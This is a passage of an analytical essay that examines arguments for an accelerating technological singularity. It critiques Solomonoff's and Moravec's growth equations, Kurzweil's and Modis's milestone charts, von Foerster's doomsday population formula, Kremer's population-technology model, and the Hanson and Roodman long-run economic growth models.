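In the best-known argument for a finite-time singularity, each doubling of computing speed shortens the next. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After two years the computers are twice as fast, so the AI researchers do the next two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If all the doublings together take S years, those after the first take S/2, so S = 2 + S/2 and S is 4 years. In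 *Can Intelligence Explode*, Hutter (2012) regards this as the most compelling argument for a singularity and traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

The original version was more elaborate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human researchers work on it, and that it falls faster in proportion to the size of the research community. That community includes machines, and money buys more of them. If c is the size of the community, starting at 1, his assumptions give

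dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R.

R measures spending, and R = 1 means that one year's budget buys, at the starting price, machines with the capacity of the whole human computer science community. Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years with R = 1, 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays this by about 17 years.

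Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years, not that it would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. His only grounds for expecting this to continue after engineers had used up the technologies then in sight were "a faith based on performance of the past".

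Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the argument can work with a weaker assumption. He began by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, as Moore's law suggests. He then judged this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. Making speed proportional to knowledge produced only exponential growth, but making it proportional to the square of knowledge again produced infinity at a finite date.

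The same contrast appears with generations of machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, successive generations take two years, six months, just under three months and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

Both versions require the cycle time to fall to zero. Suppose instead that every cycle takes at least 1/16 of a year, about 23 days, because factories and experiments can't go any faster.

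| Doubling | Time taken, no floor (years) | Total, no floor (years) | Time taken, with floor (years) | Total, with floor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3.75 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 3.875 | 1/8 | 3.875 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 3.94 | 1/16 | 3.94 |
| 7 | 1/32 | 3.97 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 3.98 | 1/16 | 4.06 |

The floor makes no difference for the first six doublings, which take 3.94 years. After that, growth is exponential, at 16 doublings a year, and speed never becomes infinite. At year four, when speed would become infinite without the floor, the computers are 128 times as fast as at the start.

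In practice, the length of the minimum doubling time matters more than the fact that there is one. Sixteen doublings a year is still an enormous pace, since it multiplies speed by 65,536. With a minimum of three months, growth would settle at four doublings a year, which multiplies speed by 16.

Ord thinks a floor on cycle time is particularly likely in AI research. Researchers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. The fast cycles improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower cycles also advance. He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would start out exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential while AI shortened the cycles, return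 to exponential at a much higher rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off.

### What physical limits rule out

Growth can also level off because A has a ceiling. Sandberg gives two physical limits. The first is that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Any growth that depends on matter or energy must therefore eventually slow to roughly that pace, which rules out hyperbolic growth and endless exponential growth. The second is the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is on the order of 10⁴³ bits.

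These ceilings are finite but very high. A one-kilogram laptop with a terabyte of storage is about a hundred doublings below the Bekenstein bound. At one doubling every two years, reaching the bound would take two centuries. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, it would take just under four years. Nobody has shown that engineers could get near the bound, and Hutter notes that practical difficulties may stop progress far earlier. He thinks that physics probably forbids a singularity in the strict sense, but that today's computers are so far from the limits that reaching them would transform the world almost as much.

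A contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection compiled by the economist Robin Hanson, remarked that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity. Such a term need not affect the early growth much. For example, multiplying the right-hand side of dA/dt = A² by (1 − A/1,000,000) prevents A from exceeding a million. When A in the original equation has risen a thousandfold, from 1 to 1,000, A in the new equation has reached 993, so the original is still accurate to within 1 per cent. When A in the original equation reaches infinity, A in the new one is about 87,000.

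Some economists, whose work Sandberg discusses, nevertheless reject equations in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from zero at a definite date in the past. Among the powers of A, only r = 1 avoids both, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that this requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time. He compares the model to Newton's theory of gravity, in which the force between two point masses becomes infinite as the distance between them shrinks to zero. Physicists treat this as a limit on where the theory applies, and they still use the theory for planets.

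He is right that an infinity at the end does not discredit a model over its earlier range. But that only justifies trying such a model. Whether it describes real growth depends on how well it fits the data, and even a good fit may not last. Hyperbolic curves once fit world population well, but later stopped fitting.

Some measures, however, could reach infinity without breaking any law of physics, because the infinity may come from the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing, even though its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. In a similar example from Hutter, a chess program's skill I rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. The rescaled measure 1/(1 − I) then goes to infinity, although the last improvements in skill are no larger than the earlier ones.

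### Which singularity does the argument need?

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find the one involving infinite progress plausible. The accelerating-change argument does not require infinite progress, because people would lose track of events once change reached some finite speed.

Solomonoff suggested that a research community a hundred times as large could deliver a century of discoveries in one year. These would be discoveries such as relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear bombs, lasers and computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand. Ord points out that even without continued acceleration, AI research running at a steady ten times its human-only pace would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

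For the argument to work, though, the kind of change that people struggle with has to keep increasing until it exceeds what they can handle. Exponential growth speeds up in absolute but not percentage terms, so whether it does this depends on which kind of change people struggle with. If they struggle with the number of new devices and ideas, exponential growth will eventually overwhelm them. If they adapt to proportional change, as when a phone twice as good replaces the old one every three years, exponential growth gets no harder to follow. Faster-than-exponential growth speeds up in both terms, so it would outrun people either way if it continued long enough before reaching a floor on cycle time or a ceiling on A.

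Forecasters can calculate a date from an equation with a finite-time singularity. If the equation has no such singularity, an advocate who wants to name a year needs a separate threshold, as Kurzweil did.

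## Do lists of historical milestones show that change is accelerating?

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for accelerating change is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which appears in several versions in *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a major event, such as the first multicellular life, the invention of agriculture or the internet. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. In the usual version both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by ten.

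One version of the argument plots key events pooled from fifteen lists, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. Kurzweil reads this as acceleration, because the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

On the chart, the next event typically comes about half a million years after an event a million years ago, and about 500 years after an event a thousand years ago. Each gap takes up about half the time left until the present, just as each doubling on the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) takes up half the time left until t = 1. The Russian historian Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, therefore objects that the chart shows hyperbolic growth, not the exponential growth Kurzweil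 claims. The chart also doesn't fit Kurzweil's claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years, except perhaps very recently. At that pace, if shifts came ten years apart in 2000, they would have come about 10,000 years apart in 1900.

### Modis's milestones

The best-documented version of the chart uses 27 milestones that Modis compiled, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. He took them from popular science books, an encyclopaedia, a museum's timeline, two university lists and a private communication from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer.

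To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important. He also assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity it adds is then

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, applies this formula to 14 milestones in human history. The Renaissance came 287 years before the industrial revolution, and the internet came 28 years before AI, which he dates to 2023. By his formula, the internet added about ten times as much complexity as the Renaissance. But he has no separate measurement of complexity, so a short gap counts as a large change by definition.

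Modis agrees with Kurzweil that change has accelerated in the past but expects the rate of change to stop rising. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) argued that complexity multiplies only up to a limit, because a system with too many links stops working well. He concluded that total complexity follows an S-curve. Each new milestone would add more complexity than the last until the curve's midpoint. After that, each would add less, and milestones of equal importance would become rarer. He later told a journalist that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind (Adler, 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*).

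LePoire notes in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that Modis's data can be read as either the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis's 2026 fit puts the peak rate of change between his thirteenth and fourteenth milestones. But the gaps between his last five milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The final gap is the shortest of all, so his data don't yet show any of the decline he predicts.

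Modis's forecasts offer a better test. About twenty years after his first article, he reported in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050. By his dating, AI arrived ten years before the S-curve forecast and five years after the last exponential forecast, so neither trend predicted it well.

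His older dates have also changed. The earlier list puts the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago, well after the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, while the 2026 list puts it 700,000 years ago, well before the species emerged.

### Singularities in 2027 and 2029

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another list, of 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Kurzweil had plotted the time to the next event, but Panov plotted the number of events per year, so a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02. Korotayev then fitted one equation to both lists:

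rate = C/(t* − t)^β.

Here t is the year, t* is the year the rate becomes infinite, and C and β are constants. R² measures how much of the variation the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| List | t* | C | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 27 milestones | 2029 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov, 20 revolutions | 2027 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |

With C near 2 and β near 1, the next event arrives when about half of the time left before t* has passed. Korotayev thinks t* more likely marks a turning point after which the pace will gradually slow. He does not expect an infinite rate, or even an unprecedented acceleration, so his view is closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's.

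The estimated singularity date, t*, depends mostly on recent milestones, because moving it by thirty years makes almost no difference to the fit a million years ago. Fitting the logarithms of Modis's gaps with β fixed at 1 gives a date of about 2027, but leaving out only the last gap, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, moves it to about 2003. Slides by Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, include a "Panov–Diakonov singularity" in 2004.

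### How a compiler can produce the line

Suppose that an equally notable event happened every ten years for the last million years, so that the rate of change never rose. That makes 100,000 events, far too many for a chart. A compiler in 2000 might keep these six:

| Years before 2000 | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
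| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | none yet |

Each gap is nine-tenths of the event's age, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the pattern continued, the gaps would add up to a million years, and the singularity would fall in 2000, the year the list was compiled. A compiler who chose events the same way in 1900 would have kept those from 1890, 1800, the year 900 and so on, and would have found a singularity in 1900.

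People who compile milestone lists can unintentionally produce much the same effect as choosing events by powers of ten. They know and care more about recent centuries, so they give the transistor and the internet separate entries only 45 years apart. They also group old events together. Modis's fifth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. He dates them all to 430 million years ago, although they were spread over roughly 200 million years. Separate entries would replace one gap of 220 million years with several much shorter ones.

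Compilers also borrow from one another. Modis drew on the lists from the encyclopaedia, the museum and Sagan, all of which are among Kurzweil's fifteen. Biology and geology teachers pass on similar lists of major events to their students. Agreement among the fifteen lists is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifteen independent observations would be.

Modis's list looks much like the product of such habits. In 24 of its 26 gaps, between 38 and 75 per cent of the time left until 2000 passes before the next milestone. Some acceleration is surely real. Archaeologists have not found tens of thousands of forgotten inventions from the Old Stone Age, and it is hard to believe that any fifty years of that period brought as much new technology as the years from 1900 to 1950. But compilers with these habits would have drawn a nearly straight line, ending near their own time, even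 if change had not accelerated.

### Do independent lists answer the objection?

Defenders can reply that independent compilers reached the same result. Korotayev found that Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while Panov relied mostly on Russian ones. Only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. Yet the curves fitted to the two lists are almost identical, which Korotayev takes as evidence of a real regularity in the growth of complexity.

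This rules out copying between the two men, but not a shared habit of spacing events in proportion to their age. Because both made their lists within a few years of 2000, that habit would also give them similar dates. The small overlap between their lists makes this explanation more plausible, because two careful compilers should have found many of the same events if history contained about twenty obvious turning points.

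The near-perfect R² is also less impressive than it looks, because the rates on Modis's list span such a wide range that large errors barely lower it. The rate rises from one event in six billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than a hundred million. The gap after the first stone tools is about 50 per cent longer than the curve predicts, yet R² is still 0.9989.

Lists of events do not always show acceleration. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed down during the universe's first few billion years. But cosmologists date early events from the Big Bang, and choosing events one second, one year and one million years after any starting point would produce an artificial slowdown.

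One could test whether the acceleration is real or comes from how compilers choose events by comparing lists made at different times. Lists from 1900 and 2000 should point to roughly the same date for a singularity if the acceleration is real, but the later list should point to a later date if the compilers' choices create it. Cutting a modern list off at 1900 would not work, because someone in 2000 chose its early entries too.

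The few older examples differ in how far ahead the predicted date was. In 1909 Henry Adams divided history into ever shorter phases and calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, twelve years later. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a series of "mindsteps" that converged on 2053, seventy years later. Adams and Hawkins used different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence.

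Another test is whether new milestones arrive when predicted. After the internet in 1995, Korotayev's equation for Modis's list implies further milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. A supporter could cite CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and mRNA vaccines in 2020, but a sceptic could deny that either belongs on the same list as the industrial revolution. Settling this would require fixing the criteria for a milestone before looking at the dates, and applying them to periods with equally complete records. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, avoid relying on one compiler's choices by collecting innovations from Wikipedia and using language models to record when and where each happened. But Wikipedia's editors may favour recent events too.

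### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Huebner (2005) used thousands of events instead of a few dozen and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. His source, Bunch and Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology*, lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, counted how many happened each year and divided each count by world population.

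Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each new tool would make people more inventive, and innovation per head would grow exponentially. With a limit, it would rise, peak about halfway to that limit and then fall. The data from 1453 to 2003 fitted a bell-shaped curve that peaked in 1873. He calculated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit, meaning all that is worth building, and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. He also suggested that the human brain might set the limit instead.

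A preference for recent events does not easily explain Huebner's result, because it should raise the modern counts. He notes that the book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He also checked his result against American patents per resident, which do not depend on a historian's judgement, and found that they peaked in 1916.

But innovation per head can fall while total innovation rises. Multiplying Huebner's fitted curve by world population gives about 23 events a year in 1873 and about 41 around 1980, followed by a decline. The total rate therefore kept rising for about a century after the rate per head peaked. This fits premise 2 of the accelerating-change argument for most of that time, but it counts against premise 3, because progress increasingly depended on adding people. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators were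 a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate per head could fall even if each innovator stayed equally productive. The patent figures partly avoid this problem because they cover only one rich country.

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary. The complaint is fair, but it applies at least as well to Kurzweil's own chart, which has far fewer events. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing. He added that some had followed exponential trends and others had not.

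Other counts give Huebner some support. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and the figures in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, so it cannot confirm the later decline. A Santa Fe group studied the codes that the US patent office uses to classify the technologies in each invention. According to Vice's *fundamental innovation peaked in 1870 and thats a good thing*, the group found that the creation of new technologies peaked around 1870, and that about 40 per cent of patents since then have refined earlier ones.

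John Smart, who studied accelerating change at the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied to Huebner in more detail. A commenter in stbalbach's (2005) MetaFilter thread on Smart's review quotes Smart's finding that newer data put patents per head back at 95 per cent of their peak. Reason (2005) reported that Huebner's own series had already recovered from half the peak rate in 1985 to 75 per cent in 1999. This recovery fits poorly with a theory of steady decline, although changes in patent law can also raise the count.

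Smart accepted that visible innovation might be slowing, but thought the real pace was still rising. He suggested that people whose material needs are met turn to things that are harder to count, such as status and entertainment. He also argued that much innovation now happens out of sight. Designing and building a modern car, for example, takes a great deal of computation that nobody records as inventions.

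Huebner replied that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology do not notice it. But thousands of small improvements can together make a car much safer or cheaper. Still, if we accept Smart's explanation, no count of inventions, however low, could be evidence against acceleration. If the hidden improvements are large, they should at least raise what people can produce with the same labour and capital.

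## Do world population and economic output show acceleration?

Population figures avoid the main weakness of milestone lists, because counting people doesn't require deciding whether the wheel matters as much as the internet. In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a calculation by Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that if world population kept growing in the same pattern as over the previous 2,000 years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

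### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a bottle multiply until crowding slows them down. Von Foerster's group suspected that crowding has the opposite effect on people, because people communicate and cooperate. They assumed that the growth rate rises with the size of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

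Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the curve is close to a simple hyperbola.

The group gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite population. He and his colleagues wanted people to cut the birth rate by about half.

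The table compares the formula with later estimates. The figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last is a United Nations estimate reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
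| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 |
| 1970 | 3,277 | 3,693 |
| 1980 | 3,969 | 4,450 |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |
| 2024 | 63,000 | 8,200 |

For thirty years after 1960, the formula's population figures were, if anything, too low. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population fell behind the formula in about 1993. But the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. The formula implies that average annual growth rose from 1.6 per cent in the 1960s to 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. Actual growth fell from 2.0 per cent to 1.9 and then 1.8 per cent over the same decades. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the group published.

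World population stayed close to the formula's curve for so long because it was already ahead of the curve and still growing quickly. A quantity can therefore stay near an accelerating curve for decades after its own growth has stopped accelerating. By the start of 2026, however, the formula gave 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual population.

Von Foerster's group also claimed that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The economist Javier Birchenall is more skeptical. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he calculates that an observer in 200 BC who extended the trend of the first farming societies would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

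### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group did not work out an economic reason for larger populations to grow faster. Kremer, an economist, supplied one in four steps.

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions.
2. Any number of people can use the same invention. A plough costs no more to invent for a million farmers than for a thousand. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast.
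3. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. Following the economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population then grows until income per head has fallen back to its old level.
4. The larger population produces still more inventions, and the loop starts again.

Kremer holds the amount of land fixed and sets output at A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. If α is 2/3, income per head is A/p^(1/3). For income per head to stay the same, p must rise in proportion to A³, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. By steps 1 and 2, technology grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is, so population grows at the rate 3 × g × p. This rate is proportional to the size of the population, which gives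 almost exactly the 1960 formula.

Separate evidence supports step 3. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before the industrial era and found that better technology and more productive land had made them more densely populated but not noticeably richer.

One objection to step 1 is that China and India had enormous populations in the twentieth century but did not lead the world in invention. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive. But in his model, population grows because technology has improved, so income per head does not fall as population rises over the centuries, and a larger population still invents more. He also does not expect the most populous countries to be the most advanced, because ideas spread between countries. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but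 Belgians can use technologies invented elsewhere.

### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the loop on estimates for 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for every extra billion people, and a straight line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Giving longer periods more weight hardly changed the slope, but the line then accounted for only 62 per cent of the variation. Growth also rose with population in three other sets of population estimates.

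These results look very strong, but they depend heavily on data from the last few centuries. The table groups Kremer's figures into longer periods and compares the growth in each period with the growth his slope implies for the population at the start of that period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by Kremer's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.009% | 0.002% |
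| 4000–1000 BC | 7 | 0.066% | 0.004% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.122% | 0.026% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.044% | 0.089% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.094% | 0.139% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.250% | 0.223% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.591% | 0.472% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Between 4000 BC and AD 1500 the population grew about sixtyfold. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have risen about sixtyfold too. Instead it was 0.066 per cent a year from 4000 to 1000 BC and 0.061 per cent from AD 1 to 1500. This mismatch barely affects the overall fit because all the early rates are tiny compared with those of the twentieth century.

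Kremer answers that the trend appears over long enough periods. By his figures, growth was below 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Growth was therefore much faster in AD 1600 than in the Old Stone Age. But the middle figure is low only because it includes the slow first millennia of farming, and the average obscures more than five thousand years in which growth rose and fell without a clear trend. He suggests that settling new land may have raised growth early on. That would help explain the plateau, but the loop does not include this cause.

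### Five lands cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't depend on the timing of growth. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby, so ideas could no longer spread between them. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most people, so on Kremer's model it should have advanced fastest.

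By 1500, regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Next came Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, its people having died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to size, this order would occur by chance once in 120 times.

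He also used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500, choosing the value for inventiveness that made the prediction correct for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

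The ranking is good evidence that large, connected populations accumulate more technology, and it is hard to explain if technology simply advances with time. But five regions are a small sample, and they differ in more than size. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

The densities are much weaker evidence for the exact equation. The model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. To match the Old World's density, Kremer also needed a value for inventiveness about six times the one his population data implied. With that value, the model's Old World population would have become infinite before 1600.

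### A few jumps or one long curve?

Two economists have extended this work from population to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, but they disagree about how GWP has grown over time. Robin Hanson sees a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

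Kremer's population figures roughly agree with the first two. Before 300,000 BC the population doubled about every 233,000 years, and between 5000 BC and AD 1 it doubled about every 980 years. Output should have grown at a similar pace, because income per head hardly changed.

In Hanson's model, the faster modes exist from the start but are too small to notice. Suppose one activity produces 1,000 units and doubles every thousand years, while another produces a thousandth of a unit and doubles every 15 years. The second overtakes the first after about 300 years, and for most of that time it is hard to detect. Total growth then speeds up sharply and settles at the faster rate.

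The contrasting model comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In simplified form it is

growth rate of output = s × y^B + δ + ε.

Here y is GWP, s and B are constants, δ allows for steady gains or losses from outside the loop, and ε stands for random shocks such as epidemics. Without δ and ε, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman used estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found that B was 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 per cent.

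Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of possible futures. In one, an epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years. Yet nearly all of them reach infinite output, at a median date of 2047. Roodman puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That figure is a probability only if the model is correct. One reader of Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, objected that anyone who assumes growth rises with the scale of innovation will end up with equations that predict an explosion. The objection is partly unfair, because Roodman estimated B from the data and could have found a value of zero. But his forecast does depend on the assumption that B is the same for foragers, farmers and factory workers.

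Roodman and Hanson therefore treat the agricultural and industrial revolutions differently. When Roodman plots output against the years left until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, the revolutions appear as small fluctuations around a straight line. Hanson treats them as the main events, with steady growth between them.

Roodman's and Hanson's models make different predictions. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be speeding up. A smooth hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that ended in 2047 would have had output growing at 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and 8.7 per cent in 2026. But Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7 per cent growth a year. Hanson's model allows growth to stay at its current rate for decades and then jump. He suggests that the next mode would double output in a matter of days. With the round figures above, farming was about 250 times as fast as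 foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. A similar jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between 22 and 82 days.

Recent history fits Hanson's account better than it fits a smooth hyperbola. But he has only two earlier transitions to extrapolate from, and with enough exponential terms he could fit almost any rising curve. Roodman points out that an endless series of ever faster growth modes would also produce a singularity, so the two models disagree more about the next thirty years than about the very long run.

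### Can ancient data tell them apart?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has argued that the early figures for population and output are too poor to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps.

The way historians made the figures supports him. Kremer's estimates after 200 BC rest mainly on written sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology, and he had only three estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. The output figures are less reliable still. For the long period without income data, the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, calculated income per head from the rate of population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. His early output series therefore largely repeats the population series and isn't independent evidence.

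Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. If an estimate for one date is too low by accident, growth from that date will look too fast, so a small population will appear to grow quickly, which hides the pattern he was looking for. He also checked whether Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the demographers who compiled most of his ancient figures, might have built his theory into their estimates. He thought that if they had any theory in mind, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

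These are good replies to anyone who doubts that growth has risen at all, but they don't settle whether it rose in jumps or along a smooth curve. The second reply makes that question harder to settle. If McEvedy and Jones expected jumps, they may have filled gaps in the evidence with jumps, and the long plateau in the farming era might partly be their work. Roodman accepts that certainty fades quickly as one goes back in time, but maintains that the estimates still contain information. He is right about large differences, since no plausible error could make foragers multiply as fast as people did in 1960. The estimates are less informative about the shape of growth between 5000 BC and AD 1500, the period on which the two models differ most.

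### The demographic transition

We know much more about why population growth stopped accelerating. Death rates fell, and then birth rates fell, first in the richest countries and later in most others. Demographers call this the demographic transition. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

This broke step 3 of the loop. For most of history, technology improved so slowly that population growth soon cancelled any gain in income per person. As technology sped up, income began to grow faster than population. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries. Richer parents then chose to have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which make the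 time parents spend on children more costly.

Kremer included this in a fuller version of his model, in which acceleration eventually ends the population growth that drove it. So the failure of the 1960 forecast does not refute his first two steps. People may still produce ideas in proportion to their numbers, but better technology no longer leads to more people. Korotayev likewise finds in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that population and output grew hyperbolically only until the 1970s.

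After that, technological growth depends on how much old discoveries help with new ones. If each invention improves technology by a constant percentage, a stable population keeps technology growing exponentially. If old discoveries help less than that, steady progress requires ever more inventors. Kremer shows that the second case, which he takes from Jones, fits both the ancient and the modern record. With his illustrative numbers, population growth of 1 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent. Halving population growth would eventually halve technological growth, and with a constant population technological growth would slowly fall towards zero. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so in this case population trends, which once accelerated technological growth, would slow it.

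### Two centuries at 1.7 per cent

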